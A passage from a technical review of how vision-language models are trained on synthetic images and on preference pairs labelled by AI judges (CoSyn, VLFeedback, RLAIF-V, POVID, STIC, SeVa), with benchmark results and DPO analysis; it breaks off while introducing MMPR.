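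Still, adding CoSyn to the other two sources raised the average score from 77.3 to 80.9. It was especially useful on charts, because a language model had written 73.9% of ChartQA's training questions, and these followed a limited set of patterns. A model trained without CoSyn scored 92.2 on the machine-written questions but 70.4 on questions written by people. Adding CoSyn raised the score on human questions to 79.1, so the new synthetic data partly corrected a bias from the older synthetic data.

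The final model also beat GPT-4V, which averaged 72.8. That was a useful milestone for an open model in early 2025, but it is little help in judging current systems. *Chartography* reports that frontier models score from 88% to over 90% on ChartQA.

Yang and colleagues wrote 100 questions about photos of nutrition labels to test whether training on generated images helps with photographs. A model tuned on 7,000 synthetic labels did better than most of the open VLMs they tried, some trained on millions of images. The test is small, but developers want this kind of transfer, since nobody had to photograph or annotate a label for training.

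### Synthetic screens for computer-use agents

An agent that operates software has to know where to click. CoSyn can also produce training data for this skill, because web pages are code. A language model writes an instruction such as "Point to the Checkout button" and edits the page's code so a dot in a known colour appears at the right place. A program then finds the dot's pixels and records their coordinates as the answer.

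The team compared training on 65,000 of these images with training on 155,000 images on which people had marked points. On ScreenSpot, a test of clicking in phone, desktop and web screenshots, accuracy was 68.0% with the synthetic data and 68.5% with the human data. Training on both gave 74.9%, compared with 73.3% for UGround, an earlier system trained on 1.3 million screenshots.

The two kinds of data had different strengths. On phones, the model trained on synthetic data was better at finding text (90.8% against 84.2%) but worse at finding icons (53.3% against 59.0%). This may be why combining them helped so much. ScreenSpot only tests single clicks, so these results don't show that an agent would finish more tasks.

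### The gap between rendered and real images

The best measurement of what rendered training images leave out comes from chemistry. In *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition*, Guan, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM to convert drawings of molecules into a standard text code, using images drawn with RDKit, the same tool CoSyn uses for molecules. An answer counts as correct only if it identifies the exact molecule.

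Their first model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained only on rendered images, averaged 94.0% on four kinds of rendered test image but only 23.1% on four sets of real drawings. It scored 15.4% on figures from chemistry journals. For more than half of those figures it gave a valid but wrong molecule, so someone using the output would have no obvious sign of a mistake.

Making more synthetic data did not look promising, since going from 200,000 training molecules to 7 million left accuracy on familiar rendered images at 90–91%. Drawing each molecule with several tools lowered accuracy on clean renders from 91.0% to 71.6% at the same number of images. Both experiments were scored only on rendered images, so either change might still help on real ones.

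Real images helped a lot. Accuracy on journal figures rose from 15% to 37% when 9.5% of the training images were real, and to 46% when 50.2% were. Other training details differed between these runs, so the figures are only a rough guide. A more controlled experiment, with three base models and a fixed total of about 496,000 images, found the same trend. This is a company preprint on one narrow task, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily. Even the team's best model, trained on a mixture, scored 96% on clean renders and 49% on journal figures.

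The results for charts are similar. In *ChartArena* (2026), synthetic charts raised a model's score on clean digital charts of numbers by 1.4 points, while human-annotated photographs and drawings of charts raised it by only 0.3. But it was the annotated images that made the model more reliable on printed and hand-drawn charts.

Repeated layouts are part of the problem. A program can fill one template with thousands of different tables, and the student may learn the template. *Effective Training Data Synthesis for Improving MLLM Chart Understanding* (2025) criticises existing synthetic chart sets for not looking enough like real charts. When Yang and colleagues drew 45,000 charts with five tools instead of Matplotlib alone, ChartQA accuracy rose from 73.9% to 75.2%. The gain is small, and the chemistry result shows that adding tools doesn't guarantee better training data.

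Templates can also make a test too easy. *ChartGalaxy++* (2026) combines about 56,000 real charts with 160,000 synthetic ones for training. Its test images are new, but they share a collection of templates with the training images, so a good score does not show that a model can read a chart with an unfamiliar layout.

### Pictures from image generators

Text-to-image models can produce scenes that no plotting library could draw. PDS-DPO, which Wijaya and colleagues published in December 2024, uses such images to make preference pairs. An image generator produces several candidates for each prompt, and a reward model keeps the one it scores highest. Open VLMs then write several answers about that image, and the reward model's scores determine which answer is chosen and which is rejected. The team used these pairs to train LLaVA-1.5-7B with ordinary DPO.

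The team tried between 2,000 and 12,000 pairs, none of them labelled by hand. With 9,000, the score on MMHal-Bench rose from 2.36 to 3.49, and the share of answers with hallucinations fell from 51% to 25%.

Other tests suggest that the model changed partly by becoming less likely to mention things. On POPE, the object-presence test, accuracy rose only from 86.1% to 87.6%, while precision, the share of "yes" answers that were right, rose from 89.1% to 97.8%. If half the correct answers are "yes", as in POPE's usual design, these figures imply that the share of present objects the model found fell from about 82% to about 77%. On AMBER, another hallucination test, the share of invented objects barely changed (7.7% to 7.5%), and the descriptions covered slightly less of each picture.

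The method also helped a stronger model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, much less. Training on 9,000 pairs lowered its POPE accuracy from 86.5% to 84.9%. With 12,000 pairs, accuracy was 86.6%.

In PDS-DPO, the VLMs answer questions about the finished picture, so a picture that departs from its prompt can still have a correct answer. Such a departure is more serious when the question and answer come first and the picture has to match them. Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues tested this case in *Text-Printed Image* (2025), using seven existing datasets. They gave a VLM each real image with its question and answer and had it describe the image. Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator from 2023, drew a new image from each description. They then trained models on the original questions and answers with either the real or the generated images.

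As a third option, they simply printed the description in black text on a white background and used that as the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored as follows, always on real test images:

| Test | Before training | Real images | Generated images | Printed descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA, documents | 94.4 | 93.9 | 79.8 | 93.4 |
| ChartQA, charts | 83.3 | 86.8 | 70.1 | 86.2 |
| ScienceQA, school science | 76.7 | 93.5 | 88.2 | 90.4 |
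| DriveLM, driving scenes | 39.5 | 75.2 | 71.6 | 67.1 |
| Average of all 7 tests | 69.8 | 80.0 | 72.5 | 77.9 |

Training on generated images worked well for driving scenes, where the model scored within four points of one trained on real images. For documents and charts, it made the model considerably worse than before any training. Stable Diffusion XL is poor at drawing specific words and numbers, so a question about a value of 45 could be paired with a chart that doesn't show that value. Training on that pair teaches the model to give answers that aren't in the image.

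Yamabe and colleagues measured the mismatch by asking a VLM whether each image was relevant to its question and answer. The average probability of "yes" was 70% for the real images and 32% for the generated ones. For charts, it was 79% and 21%. Newer image generators are better at rendering text, so the losses might be smaller today, but developers would still need to check each picture against its answer.

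### Training without pictures

The printed descriptions did surprisingly well, and they are much cheaper to make. Making 6,218 images took 40 seconds on ordinary processors, compared with almost 11 hours for Stable Diffusion XL on a high-end graphics processor. But the method mostly helps a model apply what it can already recognize, because a printed sentence about a zebra does not show what a zebra looks like. Yamabe and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Qwen2.5-VL averaged 77.1 even when trained on the descriptions as plain text, so much of its improvement probably came from learning how to answer each kind of question.

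Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Text-Only Data Synthesis for Vision Language Model Training*, went further and used no pictures in their synthetic data. For their dataset, Unicorn, language models expanded short seeds into 1.2 million captions and turned 471,000 of them into instruction data. An encoder converted each caption into a vector, which the team shifted to resemble those the encoder produces for images. They then trained the VLM on the shifted vectors. When the finished model receives a real photograph, it subtracts the average vector of the test images from the photograph's vector to make the two kinds of input more alike.

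Yu and colleagues put the cost at $0.0003 per caption, compared with $0.0068 for ShareGPT4V. Their model scored 71.3 on ScienceQA, slightly above a larger model trained on ShareGPT4V's data. On MMBench it scored 60.0, below LLaVA-1.5-7B's 66.1. General knowledge helps on ScienceQA, so a good language model can score fairly well with only rough information about the image.

The model did poorly on tests that require a closer look at the image. It scored 25.2 on GQA, while LLaVA-NeXT-7B, trained on real images, scored 64.2. On the perception part of MME, a set of yes/no questions about pictures, it scored 841 out of 2,000 and LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored 1,519. Random answers would score about 750. Yu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the remaining difference between their synthetic vectors and those of real images, which makes it hard for the model to judge positions or read text, and to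 a lack of specialist knowledge about subjects such as landmarks and artworks.

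## Preference labels from an AI judge

A program can check an answer about the height of a bar in a chart, but it can't determine which of two descriptions of a street scene is better. For such comparisons, developers can use another VLM as the judge. The VLM scores several candidate answers, and the developers build preference pairs from the scores.

Developers need to know how accurate the judge is and whether training the student on the judge's comparisons adds anything beyond training it on the judge's own answers, because a model that judges answers well can often write good ones too.

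### How VLFeedback turned scores into pairs

Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) built *VLFeedback*, the first large dataset of this kind, from about 82,400 instructions covering 67,000 images. More than half came from LLaVA-Instruct and SVIT, so a text-only model had written them. The rest included questions about text in images, medical scans and false premises, plus a small set of attempts to provoke unsafe answers.

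For each instruction, the team collected answers from at least four models drawn at random from a pool of 12. The pool ranged from GPT-4V to small open models and included Qwen-VL-Chat, the 7-billion-parameter model that the team later trained.

GPT-4V then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness (whether the image supports the answer) and ethical considerations, and gave a short reason for each score. To save money, the team put all three scales and all four answers into a single request. They averaged each answer's three scores, marked the answer with the higher average in each pair as chosen, and discarded ties. Four answers make six pairs, so the instructions could have produced at least 494,000 pairs. The team kept 399,400, so at least 19% were ties.

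One published record shows how a single misreading affects a label. The question was whether there was an analog clock with a white frame on the wall. One model denied it, and another said there was one on the right. GPT-4V scored them as follows:

| | "No clock" | "Yes, on the right" |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5 | 5 |
| Visual faithfulness | 5 | 1 |
| Ethical considerations | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 5.00 | 3.67 |

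All the human annotators agreed that the clock was there, but GPT-4V missed it. The false answer therefore became the chosen one, and DPO would train the student to say that there is no clock. GPT-4V also gave both of two contradictory answers the top score for helpfulness, including the one it had judged false.

GPT-4V was not consistent about this. In another record, models were asked to name the main objects in a photograph of a barn. One answered a cow and a calf. GPT-4V found no calf and scored the answer 1 for both helpfulness and faithfulness. It preferred a long, rambling reply about two cows, even though it noted that the reply wrongly called the picture black and white. The annotators objected to that reply's poor writing and to invented details, such as ear tags, that GPT-4V had accepted.

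Averaging the scores is another weakness, because an extra point for helpfulness cancels a lost point for faithfulness. VLFeedback doesn't have a rule that honesty comes first, as LLaVA-RLHF does, so a useful-sounding answer with an error can score higher than a plain answer with no errors.

### What training on the pairs changed

Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat on these pairs with DPO and called the result Silkie. They also trained three other versions as controls. For the first, they ignored GPT-4V's scores and always chose the longest answer. For the second, they always chose GPT-4V's answer over another model's. For the third, they used supervised training on GPT-4V's answers instead of preference pairs.

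| Training | MME perception | MME cognition | MMHal-Bench | MM-Vet | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1439.1 | 362.5 | 2.89 | 45.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| DPO, longest answer chosen | 1333.5 | 343.6 | 2.73 | 46.8 | 37.4 | 34.2 |
| DPO, GPT-4V's answer chosen | 1210.0 | 248.6 | 2.76 | 45.9 | 37.7 | 32.8 |
| Supervised, GPT-4V's answers | 1582.5 | 333.6 | 3.30 | 50.7 | 38.9 | 34.3 |
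| DPO, GPT-4V's scores (Silkie) | 1539.6 | 397.1 | 3.02 | 49.9 | 42.5 | 37.4 |

The cognition part of MME, which also uses yes/no questions, covers arithmetic, translation, code and common sense. MathVista tests mathematics with pictures. Silkie improved on all six measures, and Li and colleagues reported gains of 6.9% and 9.5% on the two parts of MME. The clearest improvements were in reading text, recognizing artworks, translation and code. Basic tasks such as identifying colours and positions improved less, so the judge's scores probably improved the model's use of visual information more than its perception.

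The MMHal-Bench gain, from 2.89 to 3.02, is too small to mean much on 96 questions. It is still mildly encouraging, because Silkie's answers there also grew from 22 to 27 words on average, and longer answers usually contain more hallucinations. Better evidence comes from another group's paper, *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), in which people marked hallucinations in answers to 146 questions. They found them in 61.0% of Qwen-VL-Chat's answers and 54.1% of Silkie's. On Object HalBench, which checks image descriptions for invented objects, the share with at least one fell from 40.4% to 27.1%.

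Training on the longest answer as the preferred one gave worse results than the untrained model on five of the six measures. GPT-4V's scores therefore reflect more than a preference for length, though length may still affect them. Always preferring GPT-4V's own answer also failed, and the model learned to write detailed replies even where the test required a plain yes or no. The preferred answers in this control all share GPT-4V's style, so the model can lower its DPO loss by learning to recognize that style without learning what makes an answer good.

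The size of that failure is uncertain. *Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the work, reported much higher scores for the same control, with 1460.9 on MME perception and 353.6 on cognition, compared with 1210.0 and 248.6 a year later. The Silkie model's own scores were identical in both versions. The control did not come close to Silkie in either version, but it is evidently sensitive to training details that neither version explains.

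The supervised control did best on three measures, including hallucination, where it beat Silkie by more than Silkie beat the untrained model. It probably used far less data, since GPT-4V would have answered only about a third of the instructions if the team drew models evenly from the pool. On the other three measures, supervised training left the model worse than before. The yes/no format probably doesn't explain these drops, because the control had the highest score of all on MME perception, which uses the same format.

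The team also compared VLFeedback with RLHF-V, a set of about 1,400 human-annotated preference pairs on hallucination, using the same number of pairs from each. Training on VLFeedback raised MME perception and MM-Vet scores more. Training on RLHF-V reduced hallucination more, but lowered MME cognition and MM-Vet scores. This suggests that training on a narrow set of labels can weaken other abilities. It doesn't show that GPT-4V labels better than people do, because the two sets also contain different requests and answers.

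AI labels are needed in large numbers, at least when the answers come from so many different models. Training on a fifth of VLFeedback, or roughly 80,000 pairs, gave an MM-Vet score of 45.1, slightly below the model without this training, while using the full dataset gave 49.9. Few teams could pay people to annotate on that scale. The data also improved two other models, both versions of LLaVA-NeXT, on most tests. The version built on Vicuna rose from 38.2 to 44.1 on MM-Vet, though its MMMU score fell from 34.0 to 33.1.

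### Whether the judge should have written the answers

The strong result for supervised training fits an objection from research on text-only models. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that popular training recipes used GPT-3.5 to write the example answers but the stronger GPT-4 to make the judgements. The improvement after the feedback stage might therefore come from using a stronger model, much more than from the comparisons themselves.

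The test used a fixed set of user requests to train several open language models in different ways. In the usual recipe, a model first learned from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the requests. It then trained with DPO on the other 90%, with GPT-4 choosing between an answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the model itself. In the alternative, the model learned from GPT-4's answers to all the requests. GPT-4 then compared each finished model's answers to 805 new instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model.

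Feedback raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points for most of the models, but supervised training on GPT-4's answers matched or beat feedback for every model. When GPT-4 both wrote the example answers and gave the feedback, the feedback stage added little or nothing. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. These results are more striking because the test favoured feedback, since the same model judged answers with the same prompt in both training and the final evaluation.

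Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a toy problem in which 100 possible answers are ranked by quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitation moves the student directly to the teacher's level. Comparisons between the student's own answers show only which of those is better, and if the student almost never writes an answer at the 80th percentile, almost no pair will contain one.

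The formula for the best solution to the RLHF objective shows the same limit. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that scores 1 higher than all the others gains a factor of about 22,000 over them, but if it starts at one in a million, it still ends up at only about 2%.

Results depend on the model being trained as well as the data. When Sharma and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on comparisons of answers from the weaker Llama 7B, it reached a win rate of 68.5%, close to the 71.1% it reached with its own answers. Llama 7B's win rate rose only from 45.0% to 47.6% with Mistral's answers.

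They allow that AI feedback could still beat imitation if the student's samples include answers better than the teacher's and the judge can recognize them. They don't extend the argument to human feedback because a language model, unlike a person, can write a good answer easily and may even need more computation to compare two answers than to write one.

VLFeedback is open to this objection, since GPT-4V was both the judge and the highest-scoring model in the pool. Its answers averaged 4.70, while the next best model's averaged 3.95. Some of that lead may reflect a bias toward its own style, but because of it, GPT-4V's answers were usually chosen when they appeared in a pair, so Silkie could learn from them by imitation as well as by comparison.

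The supervised control partly addresses the objection. Training on GPT-4V's answers worked slightly better than training on its judgments for hallucination, MME perception and MM-Vet. For MME cognition, MathVista and MMMU, the comparisons brought gains that imitation did not. Perhaps a small student model gains little from copying reasoning beyond its ability, and more from learning which of several ordinary attempts is right. However, Li and colleagues don't report the most useful test for Silkie, which is to add feedback to a model that has already learned from the judge's answers. Sharma and colleagues' strongest evidence came from that test.

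### Checking one claim at a time

If the judge is no better than the student, there are no superior answers to copy, and any gain must come from the judging. RLAIF-V comes close to this situation. Yu and colleagues used only open models and designed the procedure so that a modest judge could manage it:

1. The student answers the same request several times. The prompt and settings stay the same and only the random seed changes.
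2. A language model splits each answer into single factual claims, leaving out opinions.
3. Each claim becomes a yes/no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" The judge looks at the image, and the claim counts as wrong if "no" gets a higher probability than "yes".
4. The answer's score is minus the number of wrong claims. In each pair, the answer with the higher score is the chosen one.

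Suppose one answer about a railway station mentions a clock showing 11:20, two benches and a red train, and the judge rejects only the benches. A second answer is almost the same but says the clock shows 12:20, and the judge rejects both the time and the benches. Each rejected claim subtracts one point, so the answers score −1 and −2, and the first becomes the chosen answer. Because both come from the same model under the same conditions, the time on the clock is nearly the only difference DPO can learn from.

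This scoring rule does not penalize omissions, so a single correct sentence would beat a detailed description with one error, and the student could learn to say as little as possible. To prevent this, the team removed pairs in which the chosen answer was too short, until the average difference in length was less than one word.

Training ran for four rounds with 4,000 instructions each. Every round started with new answers from the latest version of the student, which kept the pairs relevant to the student's current mistakes. With at most two pairs per instruction, the whole process used no more than 32,000 pairs, less than a tenth of the number in VLFeedback.

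The team tested two pairings of student and judge. LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers were judged by the much larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B. OmniLMM-12B judged its own answers, so only the second pairing did not use a stronger judge. The first two results columns show the percentage of answers with hallucinations (lower is better). MMStar is a general multiple-choice test (higher is better).

| Model | Descriptions with an invented object | Hallucinations marked by people | MMStar |
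|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.5 | 67.1 | 33.3 |
| The same after RLAIF-V | 10.5 | 44.5 | 35.4 |
| Its judge, LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 12.6 | 53.4 | 51.6 |
| OmniLMM-12B | 19.4 | 52.7 | 39.7 |
| The same after RLAIF-V | 4.5 | 35.6 | 40.9 |
| GPT-4V | 13.6 | 45.9 | 50.4 |

The small LLaVA model ended up hallucinating less than its judge, which is hard to explain as imitation of the judge. OmniLMM's result is stronger evidence against that explanation because the model judged itself. Of the 146 answers that people checked, the number with hallucinations fell from about 77 to about 52, and the model's general score did not drop.

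A model can correct itself in this way because checking a claim is easier than writing a description. When a model describes an image of a station, it may add a bench that isn't there because stations usually have benches. If it is asked only whether the image shows a bench, it may well answer no. But consistent mistakes still get through, as they did in AMALIA-VL's agreement check.

The 12-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4V on some hallucination tests, which partly supports the claim of "Super GPT-4V Trustworthiness" in the paper's subtitle. On MMHal-Bench, however, 32.3% of its answers contained hallucinations, compared with 28.1% of GPT-4V's. Its advantage also did not extend to overall quality, where it won only 28.3% of comparisons with GPT-4V on the team's own benchmark.

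The team ran an ablation to find out how much the splitting into claims contributed. They replaced it with a long prompt that asked the judge for one overall score, leaving the rest of the process unchanged, and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the resulting pairs. They also tried a smaller judge, and the labels from VLFeedback, with the same amount of data each time:

| Source of labels | Pairs people agreed with | Descriptions with an invented object | AMBER accuracy |
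|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 54.5 | 73.5 |
| One overall score | 66.7% | 53.1 | 73.5 |
| Claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6 | 80.5 |
| Claim by claim, 12B judge | 90.0% | 33.0 | 75.2 |
| VLFeedback (GPT-4V) | 92.3% | 37.9 | 72.8 |

Training on the overall scores left the model's performance almost unchanged. The 66.7% agreement may be no better than chance, because the team counted a pair as agreement whenever people found the chosen answer at least as good as the rejected one. If people regarded a third of the pairs as ties, random labels would also reach 66.7%. Checking answers claim by claim with the same judge produced labels that people nearly always accepted and a much more accurate student model.

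VLFeedback's labels came from a stronger judge and people mostly agreed with them, yet they helped less, most likely because its answers came from a dozen other models with different styles and mistakes. Another experiment by the same team supports this explanation. When they used human-corrected answers from RLHF-V as the chosen side of each pair, 25.7% of the student's descriptions contained an invented object. When they sampled the chosen answers from the student itself, 10.1% did. The human answers were more accurate, but they also differed in wording, and DPO can lower its loss by learning the wording.

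After training, the student can also rank its own answers when someone uses it. Yu and colleagues score each answer by its term in the DPO loss, divided by its length $T$ in tokens:

$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Without the division, the scores favoured short answers. In a test with LLaVA-1.5-7B, the selected answers were 7.7 words shorter than average without it and 3.9 words longer with it. When OmniLMM wrote 16 answers to each request and kept the highest-scoring one, its hallucination rate in the human check fell from 35.6% to 29.5%, but it had to generate 16 times as much text for each reply.

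### Judging answers about video

A judge of video answers has to follow events and their order as well as recognize objects. *Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Videos using Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2024) introduced VLM-RLAIF, which helps the judge do this by giving it a detailed written description of the video as extra context. The model supplies its own preference labels, as OmniLMM did, and these replace human labels in the usual RLHF procedure. The resulting model did better than the supervised version on several video benchmarks.

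This description is generated, unlike the existing captions that Sun and colleagues gave their reward model, so it can be wrong. If it describes a man picking up a cup when he put one down, the judge may prefer an answer with the same mistake.

### How often judges are right

Li and colleagues checked GPT-4V's labels against human ones on 200 pairs from VLFeedback. GPT-4V agreed with people 76% of the time, the same rate at which people agreed with each other. They take this as strong evidence that GPT-4V can stand in for a human annotator. In the 2023 version, agreement was 83.1% on 100 pairs. With samples this small, the margin of error is at least six points either way, so these checks could have missed a moderate gap between GPT-4V and people.

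Labels with equal agreement rates can also differ in quality. If every pair had one correct label and annotators erred independently, 76% agreement would mean that each was right about 86% of the time. Independent errors of this kind largely cancel out over thousands of pairs. In the clock and barn examples, however, all the annotators agreed with each other and only GPT-4V differed. If a judge regularly overlooks small objects, its errors are systematic, and training on more of its labels reinforces them.

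The DPO loss makes the difference precise. Suppose that, for some type of pair, the judge picks the better answer with probability $p$. Let $m$ be the student's margin in favour of the better answer, meaning the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the loss. The average loss is then

$$-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-m)$$

which is lowest when $m = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$. A judge that is right 90% of the time leads to a margin of 2.2, and one that is right 76% of the time to 1.15. The second student learns a weaker preference, but still the correct one. At 50% it learns nothing, and below 50% the margin is negative, so it learns to prefer the worse answer.

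Some judges do fall below 50% on difficult pairs. VL-RewardBench contains 1,247 comparisons, and *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes it as aimed at cases where even the best models struggle. *Learning What Matters* (2026) gives these accuracies, in per cent:

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.7 | 34.5 | 58.2 | 41.5 |
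| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward, 7B | 80.1 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 66.2 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward, 7B | 65.8 | 79.8 | 60.9 | 73.0 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward, 7B | 45.0 | 50.5 | 57.6 | 50.2 |

GPT-4o-mini chose the correct answer in only 34.5% of hallucination pairs. In the formula above, that accuracy gives a margin of −0.64, so a student trained on these labels would learn to hallucinate more. GPT-4o-mini would do better on ordinary training data, which contains easier pairs. But a fairly good student produces mostly close comparisons, so the difficult pairs become more relevant as training goes on.

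The three 7-billion-parameter models are dedicated reward models. Two of them were at least as accurate overall as the general-purpose GPT-4o, but the third was no better than chance. Accuracy also varies widely by type of question, so a single overall figure is a poor guide to which judge suits a given dataset. GPT-4o was the best of the five at reasoning but close to chance on general requests, where IXC-2.5-Reward was right 80% of the time.

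Multimodal RewardBench is broader, with 4,711 comparisons covering correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual questions, according to *DT2IT-MRM* (2026). *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) reports that "Unclear" is the chosen answer in every Multimodal RewardBench safety case, so a judge that always preferred "Unclear" would get full marks on those cases without assessing any risk. That team left them out when testing its own judges.

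The best figures for stronger judges come from a newer benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench 2, which also covers judgements of generated images. According to *MJ1* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were right on 70–76% of its comparisons, and the best open models on about 64%. Both leading models are far more capable than GPT-4V, but these scores are not comparable with GPT-4V's 76% on VLFeedback, which was measured on a random sample of ordinary pairs. Both date from 2025, and their successors may well do better.

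Some of these errors are unrelated to vision. A judge may favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, so *MJ1* includes a training reward for verdicts that don't depend on the order of the answers. VLFeedback put four answers in each request, so it would have been exposed to this bias too. *DT2IT-MRM* describes a stricter measure from MM-RLHF-RewardBench, a benchmark of 170 samples, that makes it harder to earn credit by guessing. A judge gets credit for a request only if it correctly ranks every pair of answers to that request.

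VL-RewardBench is also only in English, so the AMALIA-VL team could not have used it to detect the reward models' trouble with Portuguese. *Lost in Translation* (2026) uses translation to extend it to 25 languages, and describes the result as the first multilingual benchmark for multimodal reward models. Until recently, then, a team training a model for another language had to run its own tests of the judge or trust the judge's labels without testing.

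## Preference pairs built without a judge

Developers don't need a judge to decide which of two answers is better if they make one worse on purpose. This only works if that answer really is worse, and it works best if its mistakes resemble those the student model already makes.

A photograph shows two men in a small boat with a television on board, one standing near the middle and the other sitting and rowing. A VLM could describe this scene wrongly in many ways, and developers have several methods for producing such errors on demand.

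### Damaging a good answer

*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduced POVID, which builds preference pairs from 17,000 requests and answers in LLaVA-Instruct. The existing answers are the chosen ones, and GPT-4V adds errors to them to create the rejected ones. In descriptions, it adds objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, changes how objects relate to each other, or changes attributes such as colour. In answers with reasoning, it inserts a mistake into the reasoning and alters the conclusion if necessary.

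In the team's published example of the boat photograph, GPT-4V changed the original answer by adding fishing poles, describing the standing man as sitting, and saying that both men were watching the television instead of one. The fishing poles are a plausible mistake because people in small boats often fish, so a model can produce that detail without using the image.

Zhou and colleagues treat the chosen answers as ground truth, even though some of LLaVA-Instruct's descriptions misplace objects. If GPT-4V leaves such an error unchanged, both the chosen and rejected answers contain it, and training on the pair does almost nothing to correct it.

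POVID also gets errors from the student by adding random noise to the image during training. At each position, the student receives the noisy image and the preceding words of the chosen answer, and its most likely next word goes into a second rejected answer. In the paper's example, the image shows a knife and a plate. After the words "there are a knife and", moderate noise makes "fork" more likely than "plate", probably because knives and forks often appear together in the training data. With much more noise, the most likely word becomes "pixel", which is not a realistic mistake and so isn't useful.

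The training loss is DPO with two rejected answers:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_n \mid x')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_n \mid x')}\right)$$

Here $y_t$ is GPT-4V's damaged text, $y_n$ is the answer produced with noise, and $x'$ is the request with the noisy image. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much each answer counts.

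Zhou and colleagues report that combining noise with GPT-4V's errors cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with an invented object from 66.8% to 31.8%. GPT-4V's errors alone lowered it to 39.6%, and noise alone lowered it to 50.4%. Training the same model on VLFeedback's pairs lowered it only to 56.3%.

A later retest found much smaller gains. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran the released POVID model and found invented objects in 50.7% of its descriptions, compared with 55.7% before training. On AMBER, 34.3% of its answers contained hallucinations, compared with 34.7% before training. The two papers used different test settings, but an effect as large as the one first reported should have survived that difference. Yang and colleagues blame the origin of the errors the model was trained to avoid. Training a model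 not to mention fishing poles achieves little if it would never have mentioned them and would have invented a third passenger instead.

### Letting the student make its own mistakes

In STIC, described by Deng, Lu and colleagues (2024) in *Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension*, the student model writes both answers in each preference pair. The team used 6,000 COCO photographs without their captions. For the chosen answer, the student describes a photograph in response to a detailed, step-by-step prompt. For the rejected answer, the program randomly either asks the student to include imaginary objects that would suit the scene, or gives it an ordinary prompt and a version of the photograph with distorted colours or lower resolution. The first method could easily add fishing poles to a description of a boat.

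The team's published example is a photograph of a skier in a blue and yellow jacket. When the image's colours were distorted, the student described a purple jacket under a purple sky, which is clearly wrong. When the resolution was lowered, it described someone in a blue and yellow suit who was "likely skiing or snowboarding". This is vaguer than the chosen description but hardly false, so the pair mostly trains the student to prefer confident answers to cautious ones. That is reasonable when the photograph is sharp, but it is an odd way to train a model that already guesses too much.

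After DPO, the team trained the student on 5,000 of its old instruction examples, adding the student's own description of the image to each question. The finished model also describes an image before answering. LLaVA-1.6-7B's average score over seven general tests rose from 54.7 to 58.7 with this description step and to 57.6 without it.

When Deng and colleagues trained on only the chosen answers, the ScienceQA score rose from 68.9 to 71.8, compared with 75.3 for the full method. The rejected answers therefore contributed a little over half of the full method's gain.

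Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) simplified the idea further in *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment*. Their method, SeVa, asks the student the same question about a clean image and a distorted one. It discards the pair if the answers are identical, and otherwise uses the answer about the clean image as the chosen one. This left about 8,000 pairs from 16,000 questions about text in images.

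Nobody checks the chosen answers. If the student overlooks the television in the clean photograph but mentions it in the noisy one, the worse answer becomes the chosen one. SeVa depends on this happening much less often than the reverse.

SeVa raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's MM-Vet score from 30.5 to 37.2, while further supervised training on 132,000 labelled examples raised it only to 33.9. But POPE accuracy rose by less than a point, and the GQA score fell from 62.0 to 60.7. SeVa's answers were also longer than the original model's, and GPT-4, which graded MM-Vet, may have given longer answers higher scores.

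The amount of distortion matters too. Weak noise gave the score of 37.2 on MM-Vet, and strong noise gave 34.6. Flipping the images left to right gave 33.7, which is surprising because flipping hides almost nothing, though it does make text harder to read. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the best rejected answers are wrong but not absurd.

### Sorting solutions and hiding the image

The largest dataset of this kind is MMPR, which contains about three million pairs and was built by the developers of InternVL, a family of open VLMs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*. They used different methods for questions with and without a known answer.

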